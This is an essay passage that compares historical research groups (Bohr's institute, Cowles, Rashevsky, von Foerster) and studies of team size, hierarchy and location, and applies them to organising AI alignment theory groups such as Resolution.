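Despite its name, the institute also did experiments, and one of them brought it a success before it was two years old. Chemists had a gap in the periodic table at element 72, and some expected a rare earth to fill it. Bohr's account of how electrons are arranged in atoms implied that the rare earths ended at 71 and that 72 should resemble zirconium, so two of his visitors, Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy, searched zirconium minerals. They identified the element by its characteristic X-ray wavelengths, just in time for Bohr to announce the discovery in his Nobel lecture of December 1922. They named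 it hafnium, after Hafnia, the Latin name for Copenhagen (Europhysics News, 1971). Some historians doubt that the prediction followed strictly from Bohr's theory, rather than from chemistry he already knew. Even so, a theorist made a claim that could have failed, and people in the same building had the equipment to check it.

Bohr's institute soon ran out of room. The International Education Board, a Rockefeller philanthropy, gave $40,000 for an extension, and TIME reported that he would use the enlarged laboratory to study infrared and X-ray spectra. The city donated land, and the Danish government paid part of the running costs.

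Robertson, in *Birthplace of a New Physics*, describes Bohr's institute as starting with a handful of physicists and receiving more than sixty foreign visitors from 17 countries in its first decade. Visitors could typically expect to stay a year or two, with no career in Denmark afterwards. Sixty stays of that length over ten years average six to twelve visitors at a time, or fewer if many stays were shorter, so the group was small at any one time even though many people passed through it.

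By the mid-1920s Bohr's programme in atomic physics was in trouble. An abstract from iCHSTM 2013, a congress of historians of science, credits its rescue to skills that Heisenberg, Pauli, Dirac and other visitors brought with them. According to the abstract, the visitors came partly because inflation had ruined the junior university posts that young German physicists would normally have taken, and a fellowship abroad was a good substitute.

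How much credit Copenhagen deserves for quantum mechanics depends partly on how one counts contributions. Heisenberg wrote the founding paper in Göttingen in 1925, and Dirac worked out his version in Cambridge. The Niels Bohr Institute describes itself as the place where the young theorists met while they developed and refined the theory. Bohr turned the institute to nuclear physics in the 1930s, and it has carried his name since 1965.

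### How Cowles got from wheat prices to the identification problem

Alfred Cowles, a businessman who wanted economic forecasting to rest on better science, founded the Cowles Commission in Colorado in 1932. It moved to Chicago in 1939 for family reasons, not because anyone had judged the city better for research. As Kapuria-Foreman recounts, Cowles had to look after the family's businesses there after his father died.

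The problem that made the commission famous starts from an ordinary question, such as how much less wheat people buy when the price rises. An economist might collect prices and quantities for twenty years and fit a line through them. But each year's figures come from two relations that hold at once, one for buyers and one for farmers:

$$q = a - bp + u \ \ \text{(demand)}, \qquad q = c + dp + v \ \ \text{(supply)}$$

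Here *q* is the quantity, *p* is the price, and *u* and *v* stand for everything else that moves buyers and farmers. If *u* and *v* are unrelated and have variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$, the fitted line has the slope

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_u^2 - b\,\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

which is a weighted average of the supply slope *d* and the demand slope −*b*, and in general equals neither. If buyers and farmers are equally erratic and equally sensitive to price, the slope is zero, and the economist concludes that price has no effect on anyone. A thousand more years of data would give the same wrong answer more precisely. Many different pairs of curves would produce the same figures, so economists say that the data do not identify the curves.

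Now suppose that rain affects the harvest but not people's appetite for bread. A wet year shifts the supply curve but not the demand curve, so the market moves along the demand curve. If an extra inch of rain raises the quantity by 10 and lowers the price by 5, the slope of demand is −2. To find the slope of supply, the economist still needs something that shifts demand but not supply.

Cowles researchers worked out general conditions of this kind. The simplest is that in a system of *G* equations, an economist can recover the coefficients of one equation only if it leaves out at least *G* − 1 of the system's variables. With two equations, one omission is enough. The demand equation meets the condition because it leaves out rain, but the supply equation doesn't because it leaves out nothing. Price data can't show that rain belongs in only one equation, so that assumption has to come from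 economic theory. Economists could therefore use the result to see exactly where they needed theory and where they could rely on data.

Economists had noticed the difficulty in the 1920s. *Trygve Haavelmo at the Cowles Commission* (Bjerkholt, 2013) traces how it became a research programme, beginning with the commission's summer conference of July 1939, which had more than a hundred visitors. There Trygve Haavelmo, a 27-year-old Norwegian on a study trip, got to know the mathematician Abraham Wald and met Marschak again. All three had visited or worked with Jan Tinbergen, who was using statistics to test theories of the business cycle for the League of Nations. That spring Haavelmo had applied for a fellowship to study, among other things, how to connect economic theory with statistical observations. In June he dropped a topic on economic oscillations from the application and kept the one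 on testing and measurement, shifting his focus from why economies fluctuate to what statistics could establish about any theory of those fluctuations.

Haavelmo spent two years on the essay, with much help from Wald. The two talked informally in Colorado after the conference, and Haavelmo attended Wald's lectures in New York. In June 1941 he persuaded Wald to spend a month with him at a remote fishing spot in Maine, where Wald helped with the hardest mathematics. Haavelmo gave away perhaps fewer than a hundred copies, and journal articles cited the essay only four or five times before the published version replaced it in 1944, so a reviewer counting citations in 1943 would have thought it a failure.

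Marschak did not. In 1942, at Haavelmo's hospital bed, he had come to accept Haavelmo's view that economic relations are probabilistic. When he became the commission's research director in 1943, he built its programme on Haavelmo's ideas, and the commission's best-known work grew from them. He also helped to get the essay published prominently, and he tried repeatedly to hire both Haavelmo and Wald, largely without success. The commission nearly missed Haavelmo, who wrote home in November 1939 that he had more or less given up on the fellowship. The Rockefeller Foundation awarded it two days later. Without it, Bjerkholt points out, he would have been back in Norway before the German attack of April 1940, and few histories of econometrics would mention him.

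The Cowles Commission's staff at Chicago changed constantly. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Economics at Chicago 1939-1955* names 13 visiting researchers and doctoral students, including Kenneth Arrow, Herbert Simon and Franco Modigliani, who all later won Nobel prizes. After the war, the commission's research associates usually held university posts as well. Milton Friedman, also at the university, attacked the commission's approach in its own seminars. Koopmans, who succeeded Marschak as research director in 1948, announced in 1953 that he would step down the following June. Collier's *Cowles Commission. Arrow declines offer for joint appointment of research director* prints letters from the search for a successor. Arrow was the first choice, at Koopmans's salary of $12,000 a year. In 1955 the commission moved to Yale, where it continued under James Tobin (Marchionatti, *Economics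 at the Cowles Commission in Chicago and Yale*, 2024).

### Why biologists resisted Rashevsky

Rashevsky, a Ukrainian-born physicist, came to biology from the electrical company Westinghouse, where in the 1920s he studied tiny drops of one substance suspended in another. Such drops grow and split in two at a certain size. At a party, he asked a biologist whether cells divided in the same way. According to a student's later recollection, the biologist answered that nobody knew or could know, because this was biology.

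Rashevsky took that as a challenge. Abraham (2004), in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics*, describes the model he built. A drop of radius *r* sits in a fluid that contains food at concentration $n_0$. Food enters through the drop's surface, and the drop converts it into its own material throughout its volume. With *n* for the concentration of food inside and *h* and *k* for constants, the amounts per second are

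$$\text{food entering} = 4\pi r^2 h\,(n_0 - n), \qquad \text{food converted} = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3 k\, n$$

When the two balance, $n = n_0/(1 + kr/3h)$. As the drop grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so the concentration of food inside falls. Rashevsky then considered the drop's changing mass and surface tension, and from these worked out the critical size at which it should divide.

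Physiologists did not object to Rashevsky treating the cell as a drop. Ralph Lillie, who reportedly helped bring him to Chicago, had also likened the cell to a suspended drop of oil. But Lillie worked out what the comparison implied and tested it by putting sea urchin eggs into diluted seawater, cyanide and salt solutions, while Rashevsky went on to a more general set of equations. Simplification wasn't the problem either, because the founders of population genetics simplified just as drastically in the same years, and their equations gave gene frequencies that other people could look for in nature. Abraham argues that Rashevsky valued a theory for making a complicated thing simple, while biologists valued it for predicting the next experiment. It also didn't help that Rashevsky did little or no laboratory work.

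Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, liked the idea of bringing physics into biology and supported Rashevsky from 1934. He also sent Rashevsky's papers out for review, and in 1936 the Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang replied with an unusually precise criticism. He wrote that at various points in a calculation Rashevsky could proceed in several ways, and chose either the one that biological facts favoured or the one with the simplest mathematics. As the calculation went on, these choices became more frequent, and Rashevsky made more and more of them for simplicity. No single step was absurd, but the final model no longer described a cell. Rashevsky answered that he could not entirely agree.

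According to a story published decades later, the physiologist Anton Carlson found Rashevsky at a desk with a pencil and asked where his apparatus was. Rashevsky replied, "What apparatus? I am a mathematical biologist." Carlson's department made him leave, and he went back to psychology.

By April 1937 Rashevsky had two research assistants and four graduate students. The next year Weaver opposed giving him any more special support, but was happy to pay for the training of one member of the group, the mathematician Alston Householder, who had started to read the biological literature seriously. The group also had trouble publishing. The editor of the journal *Growth* thought its papers excellent but doubted that many of his subscribers would appreciate them, so in 1939 Rashevsky founded the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics* and edited it himself. His former student Alvin Weinberg later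 observed that Rashevsky's papers there escaped the peer review that established journals required, although the alternative was often not to publish at all.

That journal is also the best argument in his favour. In 1943 it published the paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a young member of Rashevsky's circle, treated nerve cells as logical units that are either on or off. Hoffmann (2018), in *The Dawn of Mathematical Biology*, argues that Rashevsky's pioneering work was vital to this first model of a neural network, and that the journal gave his school legitimacy. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence, also named him as an influence. In 1947 the group became an independent university committee with Rashevsky as chairman. He later lost the backing of both the foundation and the university, and many mathematical biologists today would rather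 not be associated with him. Although his programme failed to win over the biologists he wrote it for, Pitts helped to start a different field.

### Von Foerster's laboratory and its sponsors

Von Foerster ran a vacuum tube laboratory at the University of Illinois. By the 1950s the interesting work in electronics had shifted to semiconductors, and he had turned to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. McCulloch had invited him to the Macy conferences, where people such as John von Neumann, Claude Shannon and Margaret Mead discussed the subject, and von Foerster edited the proceedings. In 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory with Air Force money, and there, according to Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster*, he essentially carried on the Macy conferences.

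The laboratory became known for second-order cybernetics, which von Foerster called a "cybernetics of cybernetics." *Ouroboros* (Prutzer, 2017) explains that the researcher studies observers, including how they set their own purposes when they observe a system. According to the University of Illinois Archives, the laboratory's frequent visitors included Mead and the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and its topics included bionics, linguistics and speech.

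People there worked freely. In a 1969 course on heuristics, the art of finding solutions, von Foerster, Maturana, the composer Herbert Brün and their students wrote and published *Whole University Catalog* (von Foerster, 1969), a home-made magazine in the spirit of the counterculture. Staff, a visitor and undergraduates all contributed, and no client had asked for it. The same freedom also led to serious theory. In 1970 Maturana wrote *Biology of Cognition* as a laboratory report, and he and Varela developed autopoiesis from it, the idea that a living system is one that continually produces its own parts.

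But the armed forces were still paying for much of this. In the early 1970s military research money became available only for projects with a clear military use, and von Foerster couldn't find other sponsors. *Von Foerster made Illinois a cybernetics "nerve center"* counts 25 grants, an average of one every eight months, up to the laboratory's end and his retirement in 1975 (other accounts date the end to 1974 or 1976). Müller, in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, still finds the closure something of a mystery, because the work is now widely considered path-breaking. But the people who admired the work were mostly not the people who paid for it, which makes the closure less mysterious.

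### The four groups side by side

| | Copenhagen | Cowles in Chicago | Rashevsky | Von Foerster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | A handful of staff and perhaps 6 to 12 visitors at a time | A director and a changing set of associates, visitors and students | Rashevsky, 2 assistants and 4 students in 1937; larger by 1946 | A changing mix of staff, visitors and students |
| Who chose the problems | Bohr, though visitors changed the programme | The research director, building on a visitor's ideas | Rashevsky | Von Foerster and his visitors |
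| Contact with data or users | Spectra, some measured in the building | Economic statistics; economists who wanted estimates | Little, until a second book in 1940 added more data | Many disciplines, but no steady user |
| Funding | Danish state, city, Rockefeller money | Alfred Cowles, the university, outside grants | University salary and Rockefeller money | 25 grants, largely military |
| Years to first result outsiders valued | Under 2 (hafnium) | 12 from the founding, 1 from Marschak's arrival | About 9 (the McCulloch–Pitts model) | About 12 (*Biology of Cognition*) |
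| How it ended | Changed subject; still exists | Moved to Yale; still exists | Lost its backers' support | Closed when the money and its founder went |

The number of years depends heavily on when you start counting. Haavelmo began work on his essay in 1939, so the idea took about five years from the first discussions to publication, and Cowles paid for only some of them. Bohr had been working on the atom for nearly a decade before he had a building. The last two entries in that row are low because they count only the years until a paper appeared, and other people took longer to see its value. Even so, a funder deciding whether to continue support three years after each group's founding would have kept Bohr's and would have had little reason to keep the others.

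### Two larger studies of laboratories

Two research teams have made more systematic comparisons, though of laboratory science. *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002) draws on case studies in about 200 research organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Hollingsworth wanted to know why some made major biomedical discoveries repeatedly and others never did. He counted a discovery as major if it won one of several scientific prizes, including the Nobel, or came close, for example with ten Nobel nominations in three different years before 1940. He and his colleagues established where each discovery had happened and what the place was like.

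To avoid the lunch-table mistake, they also studied a control group of organisations with excellent reputations and distinguished scientists but few or no major discoveries. Hollingsworth found that in the productive organisations, scientists from a moderate range of fields talked to one another constantly. Leaders had a sense of where science was heading and criticised people without crushing them, and the organisation could hire and change direction without outside approval. The control group had more departments with sharp boundaries, more central control over budgets and programmes, and sometimes so many fields that people couldn't follow one another's work.

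Rockefeller University in New York had the most discoveries. It has no departments, and a laboratory usually closes when its head leaves, which frees the space for a new subject. For many years it let 20 to 25 young scientists go for every one it promoted to a permanent post. Deficits in the 1970s and 1980s made it hard for the university to recruit, and in the five years to 1990 it hired only one senior scientist from outside.

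Hollingsworth attributes much of the university's success to its small size, but it was small only compared with Harvard. In 1999 it had about 130 professors of all ranks and hundreds of other staff. His finding supports keeping an organisation small enough for everyone to know what the others are doing, but it doesn't help decide whether a theory group should have four members or eight. His argument is also somewhat circular, because he supports his list of helpful features with the same case studies that suggested it.

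*Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research* (Heinze, Shapira and colleagues, 2009) studied groups much closer to the size of a small theory group. The researchers asked experts in nanotechnology and human genetics to name highly creative work, received more than 400 nominations from 185 people, and added prize winners. From the most recognised scientists they chose 20 cases, half then in Europe and half in the United States, and held 44 interviews.

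At the time of the breakthrough, a typical group had six to eight researchers, including students, and some had only two or three. Heinze and colleagues judged small size to have been highly influential in 15 cases and somewhat influential in four more. They argue that the leader of a small group still does research, while the leader of a large one does administration. One scientist who had moved from an industrial laboratory to a university had done no experiments of his own in seven years there. Money that the group could spend as it liked, and didn't have to win from a research council, was highly important in eight cases and had some influence in seven. Patience also mattered. One leader worked on a single problem for about ten years before other scientists accepted the result.

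However, all 20 cases were successes. Without a set of ordinary groups in the same fields for comparison, we can't tell whether having six to eight researchers helps produce breakthroughs or is just the usual group size. Career stage may also explain some of the pattern, since half of the breakthroughs came from scientists early in their careers, who rarely have large groups. Success also affected group size, as several groups grew considerably after their breakthroughs brought in money.

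Neither study was about pure theory. Hollingsworth studied biomedical discoveries. Six of the 20 cases in Heinze and colleagues' study involved a new theoretical concept, and five of those also involved a new method or an empirical discovery. The theory groups they mention depended on data from experimenters elsewhere, often abroad. Leaders in these fields also have to secure instruments and samples, which mathematicians don't need. Flexible money probably matters in both settings, but a theory group needs it more for time than for equipment.

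### What the four cases can support

The weak groups had much of what people admire in the strong ones. All four had a forceful leader and mixed disciplines. Rashevsky's weekly seminar in 1935 drew physicists, chemists, mathematicians, physiologists and psychologists, a mix that closely resembles Hollingsworth's recipe. Copenhagen, Cowles and Illinois all had distinguished visitors. Bohr, Haavelmo and Rashevsky all received Rockefeller money. Cowles had close ties to a society with its own journal, *Econometrica*, much as Rashevsky had his *Bulletin*. Knowing the outcome makes it easy to say that von Foerster's laboratory had too many disciplines and Bohr's had the right number.

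The cases differ more clearly in how much contact the theorists had with evidence they didn't control. Bohr's claim about element 72 could have failed within months, and economists could use the identification conditions on problems they already had. Rashevsky's theory of the dividing cell gave experimenters little to do. His reviewers identified this problem while there was still time to fix it, so the pattern wasn't only noticed in hindsight. In 1934 W. J. V. Osterhout of the Rockefeller Institute advised the foundation to encourage Rashevsky only if he worked with a competent biologist who understood what he was doing. Joseph Needham and C. H. Waddington, two British biologists sympathetic to theory, had similar doubts, and one of them suggested the next year that Rashevsky spend time with experimental groups.

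The strong groups also took up ideas that didn't come from their leaders. Visitors' ideas rescued Bohr's programme, and Marschak based his on a younger man's work. The McCulloch–Pitts model came from Rashevsky's circle, but it didn't become central to his programme. Von Foerster seems to have been as open to other people's ideas as Bohr was, so that openness can't have been enough to make a group strong.

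Unstable funding explains the end of the Illinois group quite well, but it explains Rashevsky's difficulties less well because his backers supported him for years before they lost patience. Whether a group outlived its founder also separates the groups clearly, but survival is partly a result of success, since Yale would hardly have taken in a commission that had achieved nothing.

Four cases can't carry much more than this. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with success, and each group has it with a probability of one half. The chance that both strong groups have it and both weak ones lack it is 1 in 16. Someone who checks twenty unrelated features will find at least one perfect match with a probability of

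$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{20} \approx 0.72$$

and a historian with a full archive can easily think of twenty features. The four groups also differed in subject, decade and country, and a war decided where Haavelmo spent the 1940s. The case for contact with evidence rests on the reviewers' letters and on the way the hafnium search worked, and hardly at all on the count of two against two.

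Agent foundations has something in common with each group. Like Copenhagen, it brings in young researchers for short stays, but Dovetail's fellows get ten weeks, while Bohr's visitors often had a year or more. It is intellectually closest to the Cowles work. Economists use the identification conditions to determine which questions no amount of data can answer, and Demski and Garrabrant's argument that testing can't establish trust in arbitrary code is the same type of result. Agent foundations also shares a subject with von Foerster's group, the observer who is part of the system, and Dovetail, like that group, relies on grants that may not be renewed.

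Agent foundations bears an uncomfortable resemblance to Rashevsky's work. Its researchers also rely on drastic idealisations, publish much of their work on forums that they and their friends read, and judge it largely by their own examples. Linderstrøm-Lang's complaint is a good test for any of their papers: wherever the argument could have gone several ways, did the researchers choose the option that fits real agents or the one with the easier proof? One advantage they have over Rashevsky is that AI systems are much easier to experiment on than sea urchin eggs, and Simplex already checks its theory against trained networks. To meet Osterhout's condition, a group that does only mathematics would need to work with someone who knows those networks well and understands what the mathematicians are trying to do.

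## Choosing the group's size, hierarchy and location

A founder who adds a fifth theorist to a group of four creates four new working relationships. Adding an eightieth person to a group of 79 creates 79. A group of *n* people contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so 5 people make 10 pairs, 40 make 780 and 80 make 3,160. Each pair is a chance for two people to discover that one of them knows what the other needs. It is also a relationship that somebody has to keep up. Much of the argument about the size of a theory group is about which of these matters more.

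### What a larger group buys, and what it costs

Resolution is the field's biggest bet on a large group. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded it with colleagues from Timaeus, a group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch in June. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the group had changed its name from Sequent because a month-old startup turned out to have the same name.

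Its founders think science moves fastest when very talented people work in one building and talk often. If one pair of people in twenty would produce something useful by talking properly, a group of 5 would have on average 0.5 useful pairs, a group of 40 would have 39, and a group of 80 would have 158.

One of Resolution's examples of what such pairs might do concerns debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. A game theorist might show that the systems behave safely once they settle into a stable pattern of play. That result only helps if practical training reaches the pattern, which is a question for a learning theorist. The founders add that separate organisations swapping ideas every six months will get very few rounds if superintelligence is a few years away. Three years would allow six rounds, and two people working in the same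 corridor could fit that many into a week.

Members of a group still have to talk to each other, and this takes more time as the group grows. If everyone spends half an hour a month with each colleague, a member of a group of 5 spends two hours a month in these conversations, and a member of a group of 80 spends nearly 40, a full working week. Large groups therefore divide, and Resolution plans to do so from the start. A handful of research directors will have substantial control over direction, culture and hiring in their own areas, and will report to Geoffrey Irving. The founders chose this federated structure to keep what they think makes small alignment teams succeed, including focus, opinionated leaders and little time lost to coordination.

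If Resolution ends up with five divisions of equal size, its pairs will divide like this:

| Staff | All pairs | Pairs within a division | Pairs across divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 140 | 640 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 600 | 2,560 |

About four-fifths of the pairs are then in different divisions, and the founders give these pairs as a core reason for having one organisation. The divisions save people's time by removing most of the everyday contact that was supposed to justify the group's size. Seminars and joint projects can restore some of that contact, but only if somebody organises them.

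A larger organisation can also try more approaches. Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, any of which could fail. If each bet has a 10 percent chance of success and the bets are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent with five bets and 65 percent with ten. But bets often share an assumption, such as that theory can mature before superintelligence arrives. Suppose this assumption has a 50 percent chance of being false, in which case every bet fails. If each bet still has a 10 percent chance overall and the bets are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 34 percent with five bets and 45 percent with ten, and it cannot exceed 50 percent with any number of bets.

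A funder could get the same portfolio by supporting ten separate groups, which might also be less likely to share assumptions. Resolution's founders recognize the danger of shared assumptions. They think most safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and they expect to feel pressure to narrow their own work too.

The better argument for a single organisation is that some costs hardly depend on headcount. AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with outsiders who lack good security. If a secure set-up cost $2 million a year, that would be $400,000 per person in a group of 5 and $25,000 in a group of 80. A small nonprofit also struggles to afford good engineers. These problems matter more to a pure theory group the more of its work it wants to give to AI systems, and a group of five mathematicians working without AI needs neither the secure set-up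 nor the engineers.

A larger group can also make it harder for other groups to hire. Resolution's founders write that experienced researchers are already scarce and that their own recruiting may make the shortage worse.

Very small groups are fragile, however. When one of five people leaves, the group loses four of its ten possible pairs of collaborators, and perhaps the only person who understood one line of work. A group of two ends when either person leaves. Five to eight people seems a reasonable starting size for a group that does only theory. The typical group in Heinze and colleagues' study was about that size, but this advice depends as much on the arithmetic as on their data.

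### Who gets to lead

Even a group of five has to settle who decides what the others work on. The main statistical evidence for flat teams comes from notes telling journals which author did what. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) collected 89,575 of these notes from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* and examined which of the 25 most common activities the same people tended to report together. Wu and Evans also co-wrote the 2019 paper about small teams.

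The activities fell into three clusters. Some authors conceive, design, lead, supervise, coordinate, interpret or write. Others give direct support, such as collecting samples or running analyses, and others help indirectly, for example by commenting on drafts. The lead ratio counts the first cluster:

$$L = \frac{\text{authors with a leading role}}{\text{all authors}}$$

A paper with five authors, two of whom led, has a lead ratio of 0.4. With *n* authors, the ratio ranges from 1/*n*, when one person leads, to 1, when everyone leads.

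Most papers have no such note, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate each author's role from details such as career age, earlier citations and position in the author list. They applied it to 16.4 million papers published from 1950 to 2015. Where they could check, the estimated lead ratio correlated at 0.66 with the reported one, so it captures a little under half of the variation.

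According to these estimates, flat teams link topics that rarely appear together more often than tall (hierarchical) teams do, which is how the study measures novelty. Flat teams' papers get fewer citations in the first ten years and more after twenty. People in supporting roles, who are often junior, publish more when they work in flat teams. Leaders publish more in tall teams, where other people do the supporting work. None of these findings depends on the disruption index.

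Two further claims do depend on it, so they share its problems with reference lists and popularity. One is that hierarchical teams develop existing ideas while flat teams disrupt them. The other is that the same person is much more likely to produce disruptive work on a flat team than on a hierarchical one of the same size.

Xu and colleagues control for team size, grants and career age, and compare papers by the same author, but they still say that the causes remain unclear. Scientists may share leadership more when a project is open-ended than when its plan is settled, which would produce the same pattern even if flatness had no effect.

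The lead ratio may also be less reliable than it looks. In *Not Just Large*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the same seven leading activities to calculate it for 150,817 papers from *PNAS* and the PLOS journals. Outside China, Japan and South Korea, where teams are more hierarchical, half of the papers had a lead ratio above 0.75 and only 21 percent had one below 0.5. That implies an average above 0.5, whereas Xu's team reports averages of 0.45 for *PNAS* and 0.43 for *PLOS ONE*. Differences in the samples' years, journals and countries may explain the gap, but the result may also depend on how each team's software reads the notes.

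A more basic limit of the lead ratio for pure theory is that, like team size, it describes a paper and not a standing group, so a group with a powerful director can still produce flat papers. Xu and colleagues suggest that a team can become flatter without hiring or firing anyone if it gives junior members leading roles. In a theory group, that would mean letting the newest member propose a definition and write the paper about it.

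An article in MIT Sloan Management Review argues the opposite, that teams that insist on being flat often lose focus because their more expert members can't settle disagreements or take the lead. Its example is a team at the design firm IDEO, which a television programme followed in 1999 as it redesigned the supermarket shopping cart. The firm's founder said that a very innovative culture can't have a hierarchy. But a few senior people later stepped in to direct how the team spent its time, and one of them explained that the process sometimes has to be autocratic for a short while.

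IDEO's shopping cart project is weak evidence about mathematics, but the two positions are easier to combine than they sound. The senior people at IDEO took control of the team's time, while the lead ratio is mostly about who has the ideas and writes them up. A theory group can let anyone propose and write up ideas while giving one person the authority to end a line of work. It probably needs that authority more than a design firm does, because it has no deadline or customers to force it to drop an unproductive definition of agency.

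### Working in different cities

Resolution wants a large group working in person in Berkeley, with other researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, tried to measure what a group loses when its members are apart. They compared 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020, counting a team as remote if its members were in two or more cities.

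In the best-known result, which uses the disruption index, 28 percent of papers by teams in one city had a positive score, compared with 22 percent for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of this gap comes from other differences between the teams. When Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size, career age and other factors, and compared authors with themselves, the shares were 20.4 and 19.5 percent. That difference of 0.9 percentage points is too small to justify choosing a city, even for someone who trusts the index completely.

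The findings about roles are larger and don't use the index. Lin and colleagues used the same 89,575 contribution notes to compare what individual scientists did when working with people in their own city and with people elsewhere.

| Share of papers on which the scientist helped to | Same city | Different cities |
|---|---|---|
| conceive the research | 63% | 51% |
| write the paper | 60% | 49% |
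| analyse the data | 58% | 50% |
| perform the experiments | 42% | 43% |

The chance that two coauthors had conceived the research together fell from 34 percent when they worked in the same city to 28 percent when they worked in different cities. The drop was largest for pairs of unequal standing. Within a city, a junior scientist was about as likely to conceive research with a famous coauthor as with an equal. Across cities, the chance was 33 percent for two authors with the same number of citations and 23 percent when one had ten thousand times as many as the other.

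Part of the drop comes from how teams choose distant members, not from distance itself. Teams often bring in someone from another city for an instrument or a set of samples, and don't expect that person to help conceive the study. Mathematicians seldom need samples, so the drop may be smaller for them. But any drop may matter more in a foundational theory group, because conceiving research is most of its work.

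### Which colleagues matter

Good researchers choose to work near one another, so it is hard to tell whether being near them makes people better. Economists have therefore looked for cases where people lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to their own work.

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. Within two years the universities had lost 13.6 percent of their physicists, 13.1 percent of their chemists and 18.3 percent of their mathematicians. Some departments lost more than half of their staff, and others lost nobody. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) used records for all 33 universities from 1925 to 1938 to trace the scientists who stayed.

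Scientists who had lost departmental colleagues published about as much as those who had not, even when the lost colleagues shared their specialty, such as theoretical physics. The final version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), confirms that even very eminent scientists had no measurable effect on the output of those around them.

In the 2008 draft, losing a co-author of average quality did cut a scientist's output, by 12.5 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. The effect came entirely from co-authors with whom the scientist had published in the previous four years. Losing a very good co-author also reduced the scientist's output of papers written without that person, so the drop was not just lost joint work. Mathematicians wrote together too rarely for Waldinger to run this test on them, which limits the evidence on theory groups.

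Students were affected much more than professors. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed everyone who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's staff, measured by citations, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, when the average student received about 11.

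Sudden deaths offer a similar, more recent test. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 leading American life scientists who died unexpectedly, and compared their collaborators with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had lived. Across 5,267 pairs of star and collaborator, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent after the death and did not recover. It fell further for those who worked on closely related topics. Physical distance mattered less, and output fell no further for collaborators of stars with good connections to the main funding agency than for others. The paper concludes that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas.

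A leading scientist can also keep other researchers out of a subfield. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the subfields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those subfields, but outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different literature, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. They seem to have stayed away earlier because they didn't want to challenge the leading scientist, and fewer entered subfields where the remaining collaborators were tightly knit.

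George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied American mathematicians who gained colleagues after the Soviet Union collapsed and many of its mathematicians emigrated. Soviet mathematics had been much stronger in some branches than in others, and the Americans whose work overlapped most with the newcomers' went on to publish less. Jobs and journal pages in mathematics are limited, so a gifted newcomer in the same branch was a competitor as well as a source of ideas.

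These studies measure different relationships, which is why they seem to disagree about whether colleagues matter. An established scientist gains little from a distinguished neighbour who works on something else, but loses a good deal when a current co-author is no longer there. A rival for the same post can reduce someone's output. Students depend heavily on the people in their building because they have no network outside it. Waldinger draws the same distinction between students and professors in one abstract of *Peer Effects in Science*. The studies also measure different outcomes. A star's death can hurt the star's collaborators but help the subject, because other people start working on it.

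None of these studies examined a small standing group whose members all chose to work on the same problem, where a researcher's neighbour is often also their co-author. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the study of subfields to areas with very small teams, such as pure mathematics. Still, the findings on students and on remote work agree. Two experienced researchers who already write together can probably live in different cities without losing much, but newcomers need to work with the group in person.

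A theory group with little money for offices should spend it on newcomers first. Current practice in agent foundations is nearly the reverse. Dovetail's fellows, who are new to the subject, worked remotely for ten weeks. Resolution is bringing people together in Berkeley, but its founders don't currently plan to recruit anyone who needs much mentoring. They want experienced people in one building so that different fields will mix, but Waldinger looked for that kind of benefit at the department level and didn't find it.

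### A federation or an umbrella body

When MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, the researchers and their friends had to work out what should replace it. MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team as an independent group within MIRI's legal and financial structure, but decided against it. The people looking for a new home for the researchers saw some advantages in the break. The team could raise its own money, control its budget and choose its agenda, and would no longer be part of an organisation that had lost hope in the work.

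But the researchers had not yet settled on a leader or a common agenda. One proposal was to start with an umbrella body that would host individuals, handle their administration and help them collaborate. Some of its supporters hoped it would grow into an organised team. Others thought it would be a mistake to push people towards a common agenda, and that they should adopt one only if their separate explorations led them to it.

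Nobody really tested the idea. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for money for several former MIRI researchers but received only a little, so the researchers kept applying individually. By mid-2026 AFFINE had become a month-long seminar that had brought thirty fellows to the Czech Republic, with Demski among the mentors. Its three organisers were asking for two months' pay at the minimum wage to prepare the next seminar. They still hope to build a hub that could support several research organisations. Demski and Garrabrant are on the five-person team at Resolution.

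In both a federation and an umbrella body, the organization's top leaders don't choose the research problems. A federation leaves that choice to each division's director, while an umbrella body leaves it to each researcher.

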